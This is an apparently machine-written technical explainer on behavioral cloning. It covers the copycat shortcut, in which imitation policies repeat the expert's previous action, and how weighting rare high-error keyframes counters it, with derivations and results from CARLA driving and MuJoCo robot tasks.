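# Sample reweighting in behavioral cloning: giving rare high-error frames more weight to counter shortcuts

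## Behavioral cloning, observation histories and the copycat shortcut

Behavioral cloning trains a machine to control something, such as a car or a robot arm, by imitating an expert. Engineers record what the expert observes and does at each moment, then train a neural network to predict the action from the observation. The trained network is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. Sample reweighting changes this training so that a small share of the recorded moments counts several times more than the rest. It addresses a failure in which the network learns to repeat the expert's last action, which predicts the next action well on many recordings but leaves the network unable to drive.

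A recording is a sequence of frames, one for each time step. At frame $t$ the expert has the observation $o_t$ and takes the action $a_t$, a short list of numbers such as steering and acceleration. The policy $\pi_\theta$, whose behavior depends on adjustable parameters $\theta$, outputs its own estimate of that action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, who proposed the reweighting method, write the ordinary training objective as a mean squared error over the $N$ frames of the recording:

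$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\pi_\theta(\tilde{o}_t)-a_t\right)^2$$

Here $\tilde{o}_t$ is the policy's input at frame $t$, which may be the current observation or a longer history. Every frame has the same factor, $1/N$, so this is unweighted imitation. At ten frames a second, a thirty-second wait at a traffic light adds 300 terms to the sum, while the moment of setting off adds one or two.

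A policy's open-loop error is its prediction error on recorded expert data. Its closed-loop performance is how well it does when its own actions determine what it observes next. A small mistake can put the car somewhere the expert never was, where the next prediction is worse, and the errors build up. Low open-loop error therefore does not guarantee closed-loop success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, makes the same point about current systems.

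A widely used remedy is DAgger, which lets the policy act, asks the expert to label the states it reached with the right action, and retrains the policy on them. This requires an expert who is available during training. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that this can be a serious obstacle when the expert is a human driver, because the states worth labeling include dangerous ones. Behavioral cloning needs only the recording, with or without sample reweighting.

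### Why a policy needs the past, and how the past can hurt

A single camera image leaves out much of what a driver uses. It does not show how fast the car ahead is moving. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who may be hidden in the current image but was in plain view a second earlier. Robot arms have the same difficulty. In a case from *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026), a robot detects an off-center mass while lifting an object and needs that information for a later grasp, after it has put the object down.

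The usual solution is to give the policy an observation history, $\tilde{o}_t = (o_{t-H}, \dots, o_t)$, which contains the current observation and the previous $H$. A policy cloned with $H = 0$ is a single-frame policy (BC-SO in the papers), and one cloned with a larger $H$ is a history policy (BC-OH).

A history policy receives everything a single-frame policy receives and more, and it often does at least as well on recorded data, but it can drive worse. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with and without the car's past trajectory as an input. De Haan and colleagues reprint the results. Adding the trajectory lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834 on held-out expert data. When the networks drove, however, it cut the distance score by almost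 half and raised the average number of collisions from 3.38 to 6.49. The collision counts vary a great deal from run to run, but human interventions also rose, from 1.30 to 2.94.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) rules out overfitting as the explanation because predictions on held-out frames improve. An overfitted network would do well on its training frames but badly on held-out ones.

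### The red light

Their explanation starts with a car at a traffic light. The expert waits while the light is red and drives off when it turns green. If the only actions are brake (0) and throttle (1), the expert's sequence is a run of zeros followed by a run of ones. A policy that ignores the road and outputs the expert's action from the previous frame is right on every frame except the one where the light changes. If the recording has 600 frames, the policy's mean squared error is 1/600, or about 0.0017.

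On the road there is no expert to copy, so the policy repeats its own last action. It starts out braking, so it brakes again at every frame, even after the light turns green, and the car never moves. The policy made only one mistake on the recording, but it was at the frame that determined whether the car would get through the junction.

An imitator that has learned to repeat or extrapolate past actions is a copycat policy. Copying is one case of a shortcut, a solution that predicts well on the recorded data but fails when conditions change slightly. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen and colleagues state the definition with two losses. Let $L_{in}$ be the expected loss on data like the training data and $L_{out}$ the expected loss on data from changed conditions. Then $\theta_s$ is a shortcut, compared with the intended solution $\theta^*$, if

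$$L_{in}(\theta_s)\approx L_{in}(\theta^*) \quad\text{and}\quad L_{out}(\theta_s)\gg L_{out}(\theta^*)$$

Their everyday example is an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them and fails on a cow indoors. In driving, the change of conditions is easy to overlook because the streets and traffic may be the same as before. But the preceding actions came from the expert during training, and after training they come from the policy itself.

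A policy can achieve low training error by copying the expert's previous action when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can infer past actions from its input. Training then favors copying if the expert's actions change so rarely that missing the changes adds less to the training loss than the errors of a policy that responds to the road.

The standard dataset in this field is CARLA100, a hundred hours of driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban traffic. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) collected it for *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, using a scripted expert that is given the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. The expert drives in a single town among 50 to 100 pedestrians and 30 to 70 other vehicles, and the simulator stores camera images, speed and controls every 100 milliseconds. The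 researchers also occasionally pushed the car off course so that the data would include the expert's corrections.

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the expert's action changes from one frame to the next. Each action is a pair of numbers, steering and acceleration, both between −1 and 1.

| Squared change from the previous action | Share of frames |
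|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 68.8% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 7.8% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 14.3% |
| 0.1 or more | 9.0% |

A squared change of 0.001 means a movement of about 0.03 on those scales, so the controls hardly move in more than two thirds of the frames. A squared change of 0.1 means a movement of about 0.3, which is a real maneuver or use of the pedals. The 9.0% is only a rough guide to how often copying fails, because a copycat that extrapolates from several past actions can get some of the large changes right.

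### How researchers came across the problem

LeCun, Muller and colleagues gave an early account of this shortcut in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2005). They trained a half-meter-long truck to steer around obstacles using two cameras. They gave the network one pair of images at a time, although they thought several successive frames would help it pick out nearby obstacles. They reasoned that because human steering is smooth, the current rate of turn, which successive frames reveal, predicts the next steering angle very well. A robot trained on successive frames, they wrote, "would simply turn in circles". They argued this but reported no measurement of it.

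Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, encountered the same problem at the self-driving company Waymo, using 30 million examples from about 60 days of real driving. Their network's input included an image showing the car's recent positions as a trail of points. Such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down. In closed loop, the trail comes from the network's own driving, so the car never starts to slow down and does not stop. To counter this, they blanked out the trail in half of the training examples.

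De Haan and colleagues described the problem more generally and called it "causal confusion". In their example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A cloned policy that sees the dashboard in its image can learn to brake when the light is on. This reverses cause and effect but still predicts the recorded actions well. To test this, they added the previous action to the input of several standard control tasks. For video games, they printed it on the screen as a small symbol. In Pong, the policy with the symbol had lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when it played.

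Codevilla and colleagues used the term "inertia problem" for cars in CARLA that stopped and would not start again. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still, with no attempt at throttle, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. After training on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, they found that the share of these failures grew with the amount of data. The extra hours mostly contained more of the same kinds of driving, including more frames in which a stationary car stayed stationary. Their policy received only one image and the car's current speed, with no earlier frames. Near-zero speed was still enough of a clue to the last action for the policy to copy it, so a single-frame policy is safe from copying only if its observation contains no such clue.

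The term "copycat problem" comes from Wen and colleagues in 2020, who focused on one source of causal confusion, the expert's previous action, and looked for its influence in six simulated robot tasks. For each task they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once for the expert and once for a clone trained on observation histories. The clone's actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. A two-legged walker fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones of a running robot never left their resting position. Across the tasks, the more predictable clones also earned a smaller share of the expert's reward, though six tasks are weak evidence for a correlation.

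The same experiments show that a history policy can outperform a single-frame policy and still be harmed by copying. On the two-legged walker, the history policy earned a reward of 592, compared with 363 for the single-frame policy and 2,428 for the expert.

### Leaving past actions out of the input

Withholding past actions from the policy does not prevent the shortcut, because the network can reconstruct them. In the 2020 experiments, the history policy received only joint positions at two successive moments. On Hopper, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features and the current action. Its squared error was 0.00038, compared with 0.0050 for a network given only the current action. The features evidently held much more information about the previous action than the current action alone did.

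A policy can also infer its past behavior from camera images. Chuang and colleagues tested a history policy that received seven successive images and no speed reading. They took frames where the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, and replaced the six earlier images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. In 40.88% of these frames the policy now chose to stop, although the researchers report that nothing in the scene required it. Only the evidence of motion had been removed and the current image was unchanged, so the policy must have been inferring its earlier behavior from the differences between frames and continuing it.

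The same pattern appears in drone flight. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), the policy copied the last velocity command, and when the researchers withheld that command, the shortcut moved to the drone's measured velocity. The problem also persists in newer kinds of network. *BPP* (Sobol Mark et al., 2026), which studies robot arms, traces it to recordings that cover too few of the histories a policy will meet when it acts.

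### The test beds

Most of the evidence on reweighting comes from two simulators. For driving, researchers train on CARLA100 and test on NoCrash, a benchmark that Codevilla and colleagues built alongside it. In each episode, the car must reach a goal within a time limit. A collision above a fixed severity ends the episode in failure, but running a red light does not unless it leads to a crash. The hardest of the three traffic levels, NoCrash-Dense, has many cars and pedestrians. In 2021, Wen and colleagues tested policies on 100 NoCrash-Dense episodes, using the current frame and six past frames as input. They trained each kind of policy three times from different random starting points and tested each trained policy three times.

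The standard version of the task includes the car's speed in every observation. Since speed is much of what a driver would want from earlier frames, a single-frame policy loses little there. Wen and colleagues therefore added a variant that withholds the speed from all policies. Their figures for unweighted imitation show how much this matters:

| Version | Policy | Error on held-out expert frames | Episodes completed |
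|---|---|---|---|
| Speed given | Single-frame | 0.0146 | 42.7% |
| Speed given | History | 0.0140 | 33.0% |
| Speed withheld | Single-frame | 0.0499 | 9.2% |
| Speed withheld | History | 0.0206 | 25.7% |

When speed is given, the history policy predicts the expert's actions slightly better than the single-frame policy, but its completion rate is about ten percentage points lower. The size of that gap is uncertain because the single-frame result varies a lot between runs (standard deviation 8.7 points). When speed is withheld, the single-frame policy performs much worse and the history policy does better than it, but the history policy still copies. *Fighting Fire with Fire* reports separate runs of this variant in which history policies ran out of time in 36.1 of 100 episodes on average, compared with 11.1 for single-frame policies. In many of those episodes, the car had stopped, for instance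 at a traffic light, and stayed there. This variant is therefore the more demanding test of a remedy, which has to stop the copying without losing the information in the earlier frames.

The other test bed uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. Its three tasks are Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D, and HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running figure. The policy receives a history of just two images, each 128 by 128 pixels, and no readings of velocity or force. The expert is a policy trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's full state. It supplied 20,000 samples each for Hopper and Walker2D and 1,000 for HalfCheetah. The score is accumulated reward, and history clearly helps here. On HalfCheetah, the single-frame policy earned 4 and the history policy earned 615. *Fighting Fire with Fire* also includes tasks called Hopper and HalfCheetah, but its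 policies receive noisy joint readings instead of images, so the rewards in the two papers are not comparable.

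## How loss weights change which policy has the lowest loss

Sample reweighting changes only the loss, leaving the recording and the network as they are. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, so it should produce a copycat rather than a policy that drives well if the copycat's loss is lower. In their 2021 paper, Wen and colleagues argue that ordinary training often favors the copycat in this way, and that weights can give the policy that drives well the lower loss.

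### Three causes of copying

They name three causes. One is the strong correlation between the expert's successive actions, which makes copying accurate on recorded data.

The loss measures agreement with the expert's recorded actions, while the task rewards something else, such as arriving without a crash. Closed-loop driving widens this gap. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, restate a known worst-case bound: if a cloned policy chooses the wrong action on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps, its total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. For the same $\epsilon$, making an episode ten times as long raises this bound a hundredfold. For continuous actions such as steering, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator's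 errors in execution can grow exponentially with task length relative to its errors on the expert's data, even when the system itself damps out small disturbances.

The remaining cause is that the right policy is hard to fit. Camera images contain a lot of irrelevant detail, demonstrations may be noisy, and the network may be unable to represent what the expert does, so even a policy that drives well will have some error on the recording.

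Work on robot arms fits this last point. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The policies used histories of 1 to 20 observations on three simulated tasks that need no long memory. With half the usual amount of data, long histories lowered success on two of the tasks, and the drop shrank as they added data. They suspect overfitting but did not test whether the policies were copying. In CARLA, by contrast, inertia failures became more common with more hours of driving data, so more data may help only if it makes the right policy easier to fit.

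### The preference inequality

Suppose keyframes are a fraction $e$ of the recording. To keep the arithmetic simple, Wen and colleagues assume that the best possible copycat errs by exactly 1 on every keyframe and by 0 everywhere else. Its mean squared error is then $e$. Let $\theta_R$ stand for the parameters that earn the most reward among all those the network can have, and $L(\theta_R)$ for their unweighted loss on the recording. The copycat has the lower loss whenever

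$$L(\theta_R) > e$$

In the red-light recording, the policy that never moves has a loss of $e \approx 0.0017$. A policy that responds correctly to the light still has a higher loss, $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, if it is off by 0.05 on every frame, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Under the inequality, copying becomes more likely when the expert changes its action less often, because $e$ falls, and when the task is harder to imitate, because $L(\theta_R)$ rises. Spencer and colleagues object to the diagnosis of causal confusion, arguing that the policy in those experiments could observe everything that mattered and failed because it had too little data or a network unable to represent the expert. They say plain cloning recovers the expert with enough data and a suitable network. In that case $L(\theta_R)$ can fall to zero and the inequality cannot hold, so the two accounts are consistent there.

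Raising the copycat's loss by other means should also help. In *BPP*, policies that predicted the next 50 actions at once kept track of their progress through a task much better in closed loop than policies that predicted 10. The researchers think the longer predictions produced more robust features. Another possible reason, based on the inequality, is that longer predictions raise the copycat's loss, because almost every training example then contains some change and repeating the last action is a poor guess for 50 steps ahead.

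### Adding weights

Wen and colleagues take the data, network and optimizer as given, so they cannot make the good policy easier to fit. They increase the influence of the keyframes instead, by giving each frame a loss weight $w_t$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t\left(\pi_\theta(\tilde{o}_t)-a_t\right)^2$$

Giving a frame a weight of 5 has the same effect on the summed loss as including it five times in the recording. The copycat makes all its errors on keyframes, so its loss rises in proportion to their weight.

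But the good policy also makes errors on keyframes, so its loss rises too. Whether the order changes depends on which loss rises faster. Wen and colleagues do not calculate this, so the derivation below extends their argument.

Let the good policy's mean squared error be $k$ on keyframes and $m$ on ordinary frames. Give every keyframe the weight $W$ and every other frame the weight 1. Per frame of the recording, the two losses are

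$$L_{\text{copycat}} = We, \qquad L_{\text{good}} = Wek + (1-e)m$$

The good policy has the lower loss if $We > Wek + (1-e)m$. Moving the keyframe terms to one side gives $We(1-k) > (1-e)m$, and so, as long as $k$ is below 1,

$$W > \frac{(1-e)\,m}{e\,(1-k)}$$

The numerator is the copycat's advantage on ordinary frames, and the denominator is the good policy's advantage on keyframes before weighting. If $k$ is 1 or more, the good policy does no better than the copycat on keyframes, so no weight can make its total loss lower than the copycat's.

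In a recording where 2% of frames are keyframes, a good policy might have an error of 0.2 on those frames and 0.03 on the rest. Its unweighted loss is $0.02 \times 0.2 + 0.98 \times 0.03 \approx 0.033$, compared with 0.020 for the copycat, so ordinary training favors the copycat. The good policy has the lower loss when the keyframe weight $W$ is above the threshold of $0.0294/0.016 \approx 1.84$. The table shows both losses at several weights. Each loss is divided by the average weight, $We + (1-e)$, which keeps the figures on one scale without changing which policy has the lower loss.

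| Keyframe weight $W$ | Copycat's loss | Good policy's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 1.84 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 0.290 | 0.079 |

At $W = 5$ the keyframes are still 2% of the frames but carry 9.3% of the total weight.

If only 0.2% of frames are keyframes, the threshold rises to about 18.7. If the good policy's error on ordinary frames is 0.1 instead of 0.03, the threshold is about 6.1. A weight of 5 would be too small in both cases. Nobody knows $k$ and $m$ before training, so Wen and colleagues chose the weight by trying several values and comparing how well the policies performed.

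The same algebra works for any two policies whose errors are known, so we can check it against the CARLA results. Wen and colleagues gave a weight of 5 to the tenth of the frames with the highest copycat error. In the version with speed, the unweighted history policy ended with a training error of 0.0572 on those frames and 0.0109 on the others. The reweighted policy had 0.0455 and 0.0143. With these errors, the reweighted policy has the lower loss when $W$ exceeds about 2.6. The unweighted policy therefore has the lower loss at a weight of 1, and the reweighted policy has the lower loss at 5, as expected. However, according to the appendix, they trained these policies on absolute error, while the reported losses are squared errors.

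Weights also change which output has the lowest loss when the input leaves the expert's action uncertain. Suppose the expert sets off in 30% of the frames that look alike to the policy and keeps braking in the rest. With brake as 0 and throttle as 1, the output with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.3. If the frames where the expert sets off have weight 5 and the others have weight 1, it is the weighted average, $1.5/(1.5+0.7) \approx 0.68$. The reweighted policy therefore favors setting off more than the expert did. This helps a car that would otherwise never start, but it could also cause false starts.

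### A policy that copies only where copying works

Wen and colleagues call their argument "not fully rigorous or comprehensive". They concede in a footnote that some other set of parameters might earn more reward than the copycat and have a lower loss. They compare only two policies, and a network can learn many others.

A mixed policy could copy the previous action on ordinary frames and react to the road on keyframes. In the worked example, it has no error on ordinary frames and an error of 0.2 on keyframes. Its unweighted loss is 0.004, compared with 0.020 for the copycat and 0.033 for the good policy. At $W = 5$ its normalized loss is 0.019, still the lowest of the three. It has a lower loss than the good policy at every weight because the two are equally accurate on keyframes and copying gives the right action on ordinary frames, so weighting does not penalize copying there.

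The unweighted history policy in CARLA may have been such a mixture. A copycat predictor had an average squared error of 0.0160 on the expert's driving, while the history policy had 0.0140 on held-out frames when given the speed. If the two figures are comparable, the policy must have used more than past actions, but they may cover different stretches of driving.

A mixed policy can still drive well. Spencer and colleagues point out that a good controller often has to depend on its past actions to behave smoothly. The danger is what they call latching, where a car that brakes by mistake keeps braking because its last action was to brake.

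At the traffic light, an error of 0.2 on keyframes could mean that the mixed policy misses the change to green at one light in five, and latching could then keep it stopped. In the recording, the expert is already moving by the next frame, so that frame is an ordinary one, and the mixed policy has learned to copy its previous action on ordinary frames. On the road, its previous action was to brake, so it brakes again. If it gets only one chance at each light, it passes ten lights in a row in about 11% of trips ($0.8^{10}$). The good policy can also miss the change, but it can still start a frame later because it responds to the light being green.

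This weakens the argument for reweighting but does not refute it. To react on keyframes, the mixed policy has to detect from the images when to stop copying. Its weighted loss before normalization is $Wek$, so with a larger weight, any improvement on keyframes reduces this loss by more. Weighting can therefore push a policy to respond to the road when the expert did, even if it keeps copying in between.

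A network can also lower its error on keyframes by memorizing them, without learning anything useful. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues observed this in image classifiers (*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, 2020). They trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair color was correlated with gender, and gave the rarer combinations of the two more weight. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of held-out images in its worst group. The largest made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of held-out images in its worst group. The researchers concluded that the large networks relied on gender for the common groups and memorized the rare examples.

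Weights have other limits. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that their effect fades as training continues if the network is flexible enough to separate all its training examples. Weights also cannot supply a cause of the expert's action that is missing from the policy's input. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) studies this situation.

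### Whether training finds the policy with the lowest loss

The argument also assumes that training reaches the lowest available loss. Wen and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for the copycat, reasoning that copying is such a simple function that the network should find it easily. That reasoning doesn't apply to the good policy, and their own results show that training can fail to find it.

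When Wen and colleagues withheld the speed in CARLA, the unweighted history policy ended with an unweighted training loss of 0.0217. The reweighted policy ended with 0.0167, although it was trained on a different objective. Its errors were lower on both keyframes and ordinary frames, so it would have the lower loss at any weight, including 1. The preference inequality cannot explain this result, since the better policy already had the lower loss and ordinary training did not find it. Wen and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that rebalancing the data steered the optimizer away from a shortcut. If they are right, weights can help by changing the course of training as well as by changing which policy has the lowest loss. The caution about absolute and squared errors applies to this result too.

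Controlled experiments outside imitation learning have produced similar failures. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, built inputs with six features. Five were easy to extract but gave the right label only 60% of the time. The sixth was always right but hard to extract, because it depended on whether a hidden subset of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. When the hard feature was complex enough, transformers trained on an unlimited supply of new examples failed to learn it. They also could not memorize examples they saw only once, so their loss stayed well above the level achievable with the sixth feature.

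*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easy it is to extract. In one dataset, one feature was right 90% of the time, and another was right 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the stronger signal more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias. A driving policy's own past actions may be a strong signal of this kind, since they are much easier to recover from a history than the state of a distant traffic light. These were classification tasks, and nobody has run the same test on a driving policy.

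Several solutions may also have nearly the same loss, in which case comparing their losses does not show which one training will reach. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples. One feature always matched the label, while a larger one matched it 90% of the time. The classifier reached a training loss of about one billionth, yet it relied on the larger feature and fitted the exceptions using random noise. When the researchers reversed the larger feature's relation to the label, accuracy fell below 40%. They attribute this to cross-entropy, the classification loss they used, so the result does not carry over directly to squared error.

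In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen and colleagues adopt this second view, which their definition of a shortcut already implies. They attribute whether a network learns a shortcut or the intended solution to neural networks' bias toward simple functions. To illustrate this, they trained a small network on points from a curve containing $x^5$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. A similar curve containing $x^4$ fits these points almost as well. They gave the network either $x^4$ or $x^5$ as an extra input and kept the labels the same. Both versions fitted the training points, but for $x$ between 1 and 2, where the curves separate, each followed the curve that matched its extra input.

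Whether a policy copies its previous action depends on the kind of policy as well as on how rarely the expert changes its action. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang et al., 2025) compared policies that output a single best action with diffusion policies on three simulated robot-arm tasks, measuring how well each policy's previous action predicted its next one. The single-output policies' actions were more predictable than the expert's, which is a sign of copying, but the diffusion policies' actions were much less predictable.

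Weights can also make training less stable. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, give an example with one parameter and two valleys in the loss. The deeper valley, at 1, belongs to a group that should count for 60% of the loss but supplies 10% of the data, so each of its examples has a weight of 6. The shallower valley, at −1, belongs to the common group. Near 1, only the rare examples move the parameter, and at the learning rate in the paper, each one moves it to the other side of the valley and twice as far from the bottom. A parameter that starts at 1.1 moves to 0.8, then 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. It is then in the shallower valley, where the common examples have small weights, so the steps are smaller and the parameter settles at −1.

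Resampling avoids this by drawing the rare group more often and giving each example a weight of 1. The average gradient is the same, but each rare example only halves the distance to the bottom of the valley. In behavioral cloning, this would mean drawing keyframes five times as often instead of multiplying their loss by 5. The danger was probably smaller in CARLA, where Wen and colleagues averaged each step over 120 frames. About 12 of these would be keyframes if drawn at random, so no single heavily weighted frame could move the parameters very far.

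## Scoring frames and turning the scores into weights

In the examples so far, the keyframes were already marked. Marking them by hand is impractical for a large dataset, since a hundred hours of driving at ten frames a second comes to 3.6 million frames. Wen and colleagues find keyframes automatically by training a small network that can only copy, then looking for the frames where it fails.

### The algorithm

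The procedure in their 2021 paper has four steps:

1. Train a copycat predictor on the expert's action sequences.
2. Compute the predictor's error on every frame.
3. Turn each error into a loss weight.
4. Train the policy on the weighted loss.

The copycat predictor $\psi$ is a network with two layers whose only inputs are the expert's past actions. It has no camera images and no speed reading, so it has no information about traffic lights or other cars. Training looks for the version with the lowest mean squared error on the recording:

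$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\left(\psi(a_{t-1},a_{t-2},\dots)-a_t\right)^2$$

The squared error of the trained predictor on frame $t$ is that frame's action prediction error:

$$\mathrm{APE}_t=\left(\psi^*(a_{t-1},a_{t-2},\dots)-a_t\right)^2$$

The loss weight is $w_t=f(\mathrm{APE}_t)$, where $f$ is any function that never decreases as the error grows. The policy then trains on the weighted loss from the previous section.

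The scores stay fixed while the policy trains, so one set of weights can be used to train any number of policies. The predictor works on short lists of numbers instead of images, and preprocessing took less than 15 minutes even in the largest environment. The predictor and the weights are no longer needed after training. The policy has the same network and inputs as an unweighted history policy and takes the same computation to run.

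### A worked example

Suppose the throttle in a short recording is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and a predictor receives only the previous action. After a 0, the next action is 0 three times and 1 once, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.25. After a 1, the next action is always 1.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's throttle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
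| Prediction | none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Action prediction error | none | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Frame 5, where the expert sets off, has nine times the error of any other frame. In the last row, the highest-scoring frame has a weight of 5 and the rest have a weight of 1. A policy that repeats the expert's last action makes its only mistake at frame 5, so its summed loss rises from 1 to 5.

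The contrast is sharper in a longer recording. If the expert waits for thirty seconds, the prediction after a 0 is about 0.003, so the action prediction error is about 0.99 when the expert sets off and about 0.00001 on each frame of the wait.

When the predictor takes several past actions as input, the score differs from how much the action changed. If the expert turns the wheel steadily, with steering values of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the predictor can extrapolate by adding the last change to the last action. It misses by 0.1 when the turn begins and is right on every later frame, although the action is still changing. The score is therefore high only at the start of the turn.

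More inputs also make overfitting easier. In the seven-frame recording, the pattern 0, 0, 0, 0 appears only once, followed by a 1. A predictor that receives the last four actions could learn to output 1 there, which would reduce the error at the only keyframe to zero. For small datasets, Wen and colleagues suggest cross-validation, which means splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with a predictor trained on the others. Splitting by whole drives is safer than splitting by single frames, because neighboring frames have almost the same action history.

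Some evidence suggests that the score finds frames where copying does harm. On one held-out drive in CARLA, which included a right turn and a stop at a red light, Wen and colleagues found that the unweighted history policy's errors rose and fell with the score. They also compared the history policy with a single-frame policy on many held-out frames, giving both the speed. On keyframes, the frames that the score selects, the history policy had a higher squared error (0.0481 against 0.0422), while on the other frames it had a lower one (0.0102 against 0.0116), as one would expect from a policy that copies. Without the speed, the history policy did better on both kinds of frame, probably because the single-frame policy could not tell how fast it was going.

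### The step function

Wen and colleagues tried two ways of turning errors into weights. One, a step function, gives a weight of $W$ to the frames with the highest errors and a weight of 1 to all others. They tested six settings for it, combining the top 10% or 20% of frames with a weight of 3, 5 or 10. In CARLA they chose a weight of 5 for the top 10%, with and without the speed.

At that setting the average weight is $0.1\times5+0.9\times1=1.4$. Keyframes contribute 0.5 of this, so their share of the total weight rises from 10% to 36%. Their share of the loss is larger because policies make bigger errors on them. With the training errors of the unweighted history policy from the previous section (0.0572 on keyframes and 0.0109 elsewhere), keyframes account for 37% of the squared error before weighting and 74% after.

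Unequal weights also make the training loss depend more heavily on fewer frames. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}$$

It estimates how many equally weighted frames would give an average with the same random error, if all frames were independent and equally noisy. For the CARLA setting it is $(1.4N)^2/(3.4N)\approx0.58N$, or 58% of the data. The same arithmetic for all six settings in the search gives:

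| Frames weighted | $W$ | Keyframes' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 3 | 25% | 80% |
| Top 10% | 5 | 36% | 58% |
| Top 10% | 10 | 53% | 33% |
| Top 20% | 3 | 43% | 75% |
| Top 20% | 5 | 56% | 56% |
| Top 20% | 10 | 71% | 38% |

Losing two fifths of the effective data should matter little with millions of driving frames, even though neighboring frames are so similar that far fewer are independent. The loss could matter on HalfCheetah, where the expert supplied only 1,000 samples and the top 10% is about 100. Policies trained with the step function earned less reward there than those trained with unweighted imitation, though their results varied widely between runs.

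The step function uses only the ranking of the errors, so it marks 10% of the frames in any recording, however often the expert changed its action. That share is plausible for CARLA100, where Chuang and colleagues counted large action changes in 9.0% of frames. In a recording of quiet motorway driving, the top 10% would include many frames that the predictor got almost right.

In the CARLA training, the effect of a weight of 5 depends on the control, because the policy's loss already has a separate factor for each one: 0.5 for steering, 0.45 for throttle and 0.05 for the brake. A braking error on a keyframe has a total factor of $5\times0.05=0.25$, half that of an equal steering error on an ordinary frame. Slowing down also involves releasing the throttle, and a throttle error on a keyframe has a much larger factor of $5\times0.45=2.25$.

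Training in CARLA used absolute error, which favors the weighted median of the expert's possible actions instead of their weighted average. In the earlier example, where the expert sets off in 30% of the frames that look alike, the median is to brake. It switches to setting off once the frames where the expert sets off have a weight above $0.7/0.3\approx2.3$. A moderate change in $W$ can therefore reverse the output, whereas under squared error the output shifts gradually.

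### The softmax function and its temperature

The softmax function takes the size of each error into account. It works within a minibatch, the small group of frames that training processes in one step:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\tau\,\mathrm{APE}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{APE}_j}}$$

Wen and colleagues searched over values of the temperature $\tau$ from 0.1 to 10 and chose 0.2 for Hopper and Walker2D and 0.1 for HalfCheetah. Softmax weights gave higher reward than step weights on all three tasks. Wen and colleagues also found softmax easier to tune because it has one setting instead of two. For CARLA, they reported results only for the step function.

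Wen and colleagues' printed formula multiplies the error by the temperature. Formulas normally divide by a temperature, and their results suggest that they did so in practice. On Walker2D, the copycat predictor's average error on the expert's actions is 0.0247. Multiplying the errors by a temperature of 0.2 would give a frame with ten times that error only 5% more weight than a frame with no error, which is almost the same as unweighted imitation. Yet the average reward rose from 614 to 769. Dividing by 0.2 would give the same frame 3.4 times the weight of a frame with no error.

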